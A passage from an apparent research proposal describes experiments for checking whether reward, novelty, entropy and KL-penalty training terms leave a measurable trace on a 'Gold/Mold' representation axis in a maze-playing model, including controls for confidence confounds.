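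Visited squares in the maze would have to stay as they were, so that the model could tell new squares from old ones only by remembering its moves. Some squares would be junctions, and others would be corridors where the program accepts only one direction.

| Trained on | Moves to compare | A trace would appear as |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward | Onto Gold, onto Mold | Gold higher on the axis |
| Novelty bonus | To new squares, to old ones | New squares higher |
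| Entropy in the reward | Towards junctions, towards corridors | Junctions higher |
| Entropy in the loss | Towards junctions, towards corridors | Little or no difference expected |
| KL penalty in the reward | Usual for the reference, unusual for it | Usual moves higher |

The researchers would take all measurements with the weights frozen and the bonuses off, then subtract any difference already present in the untrained model. They would also train a copy with bonuses of the same sizes given at random, to see how training affects the axis when no behavior reliably earns a bonus.

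To test the KL penalty, the researchers would have to use a reference other than the original model, such as a model that goes north 90% of the time. A copy of the original model would start out matching the original exactly, so the penalty would be zero and would stay there unless another term moved the copy away. Training with the new reference would amount to imitating it. Since supervised imitation was enough to produce most of the effects in the original maze, the researchers should also train another copy on examples of the same habit, without the penalty, for comparison. If both copies placed northward moves high on the axis, the result would reflect learning what to do, not the penalty itself.

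Differences in confidence could mislead the researchers in several rows. Steering towards Mold makes a model less sure of its answers, and an entropy term trains a model to be less decided. An entropy-trained copy might therefore be nearer to Mold just because it is uncertain, even if nothing is going badly for it. A model may also be less sure of its next move on new squares than on familiar ones, which could hide a real effect of the novelty bonus. The researchers should compare moves that the model made with about the same probability.

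A failure to find a trace would be informative only if the copy had learned its task. The Llama model in the replication never mastered the maze and never developed the opposition between Gold and Mold, so we couldn't draw conclusions about novelty from a copy that hadn't learned to seek new squares.

If new squares did come out higher on the axis, the researchers could then steer the novelty-trained copy along it to see whether the copy explored more or less. They could also have the copy watch another player, as Williams suggests for the original axis. If it placed the other player's discoveries as high as its own, it would be tracking how exploration was going, regardless of who was exploring.
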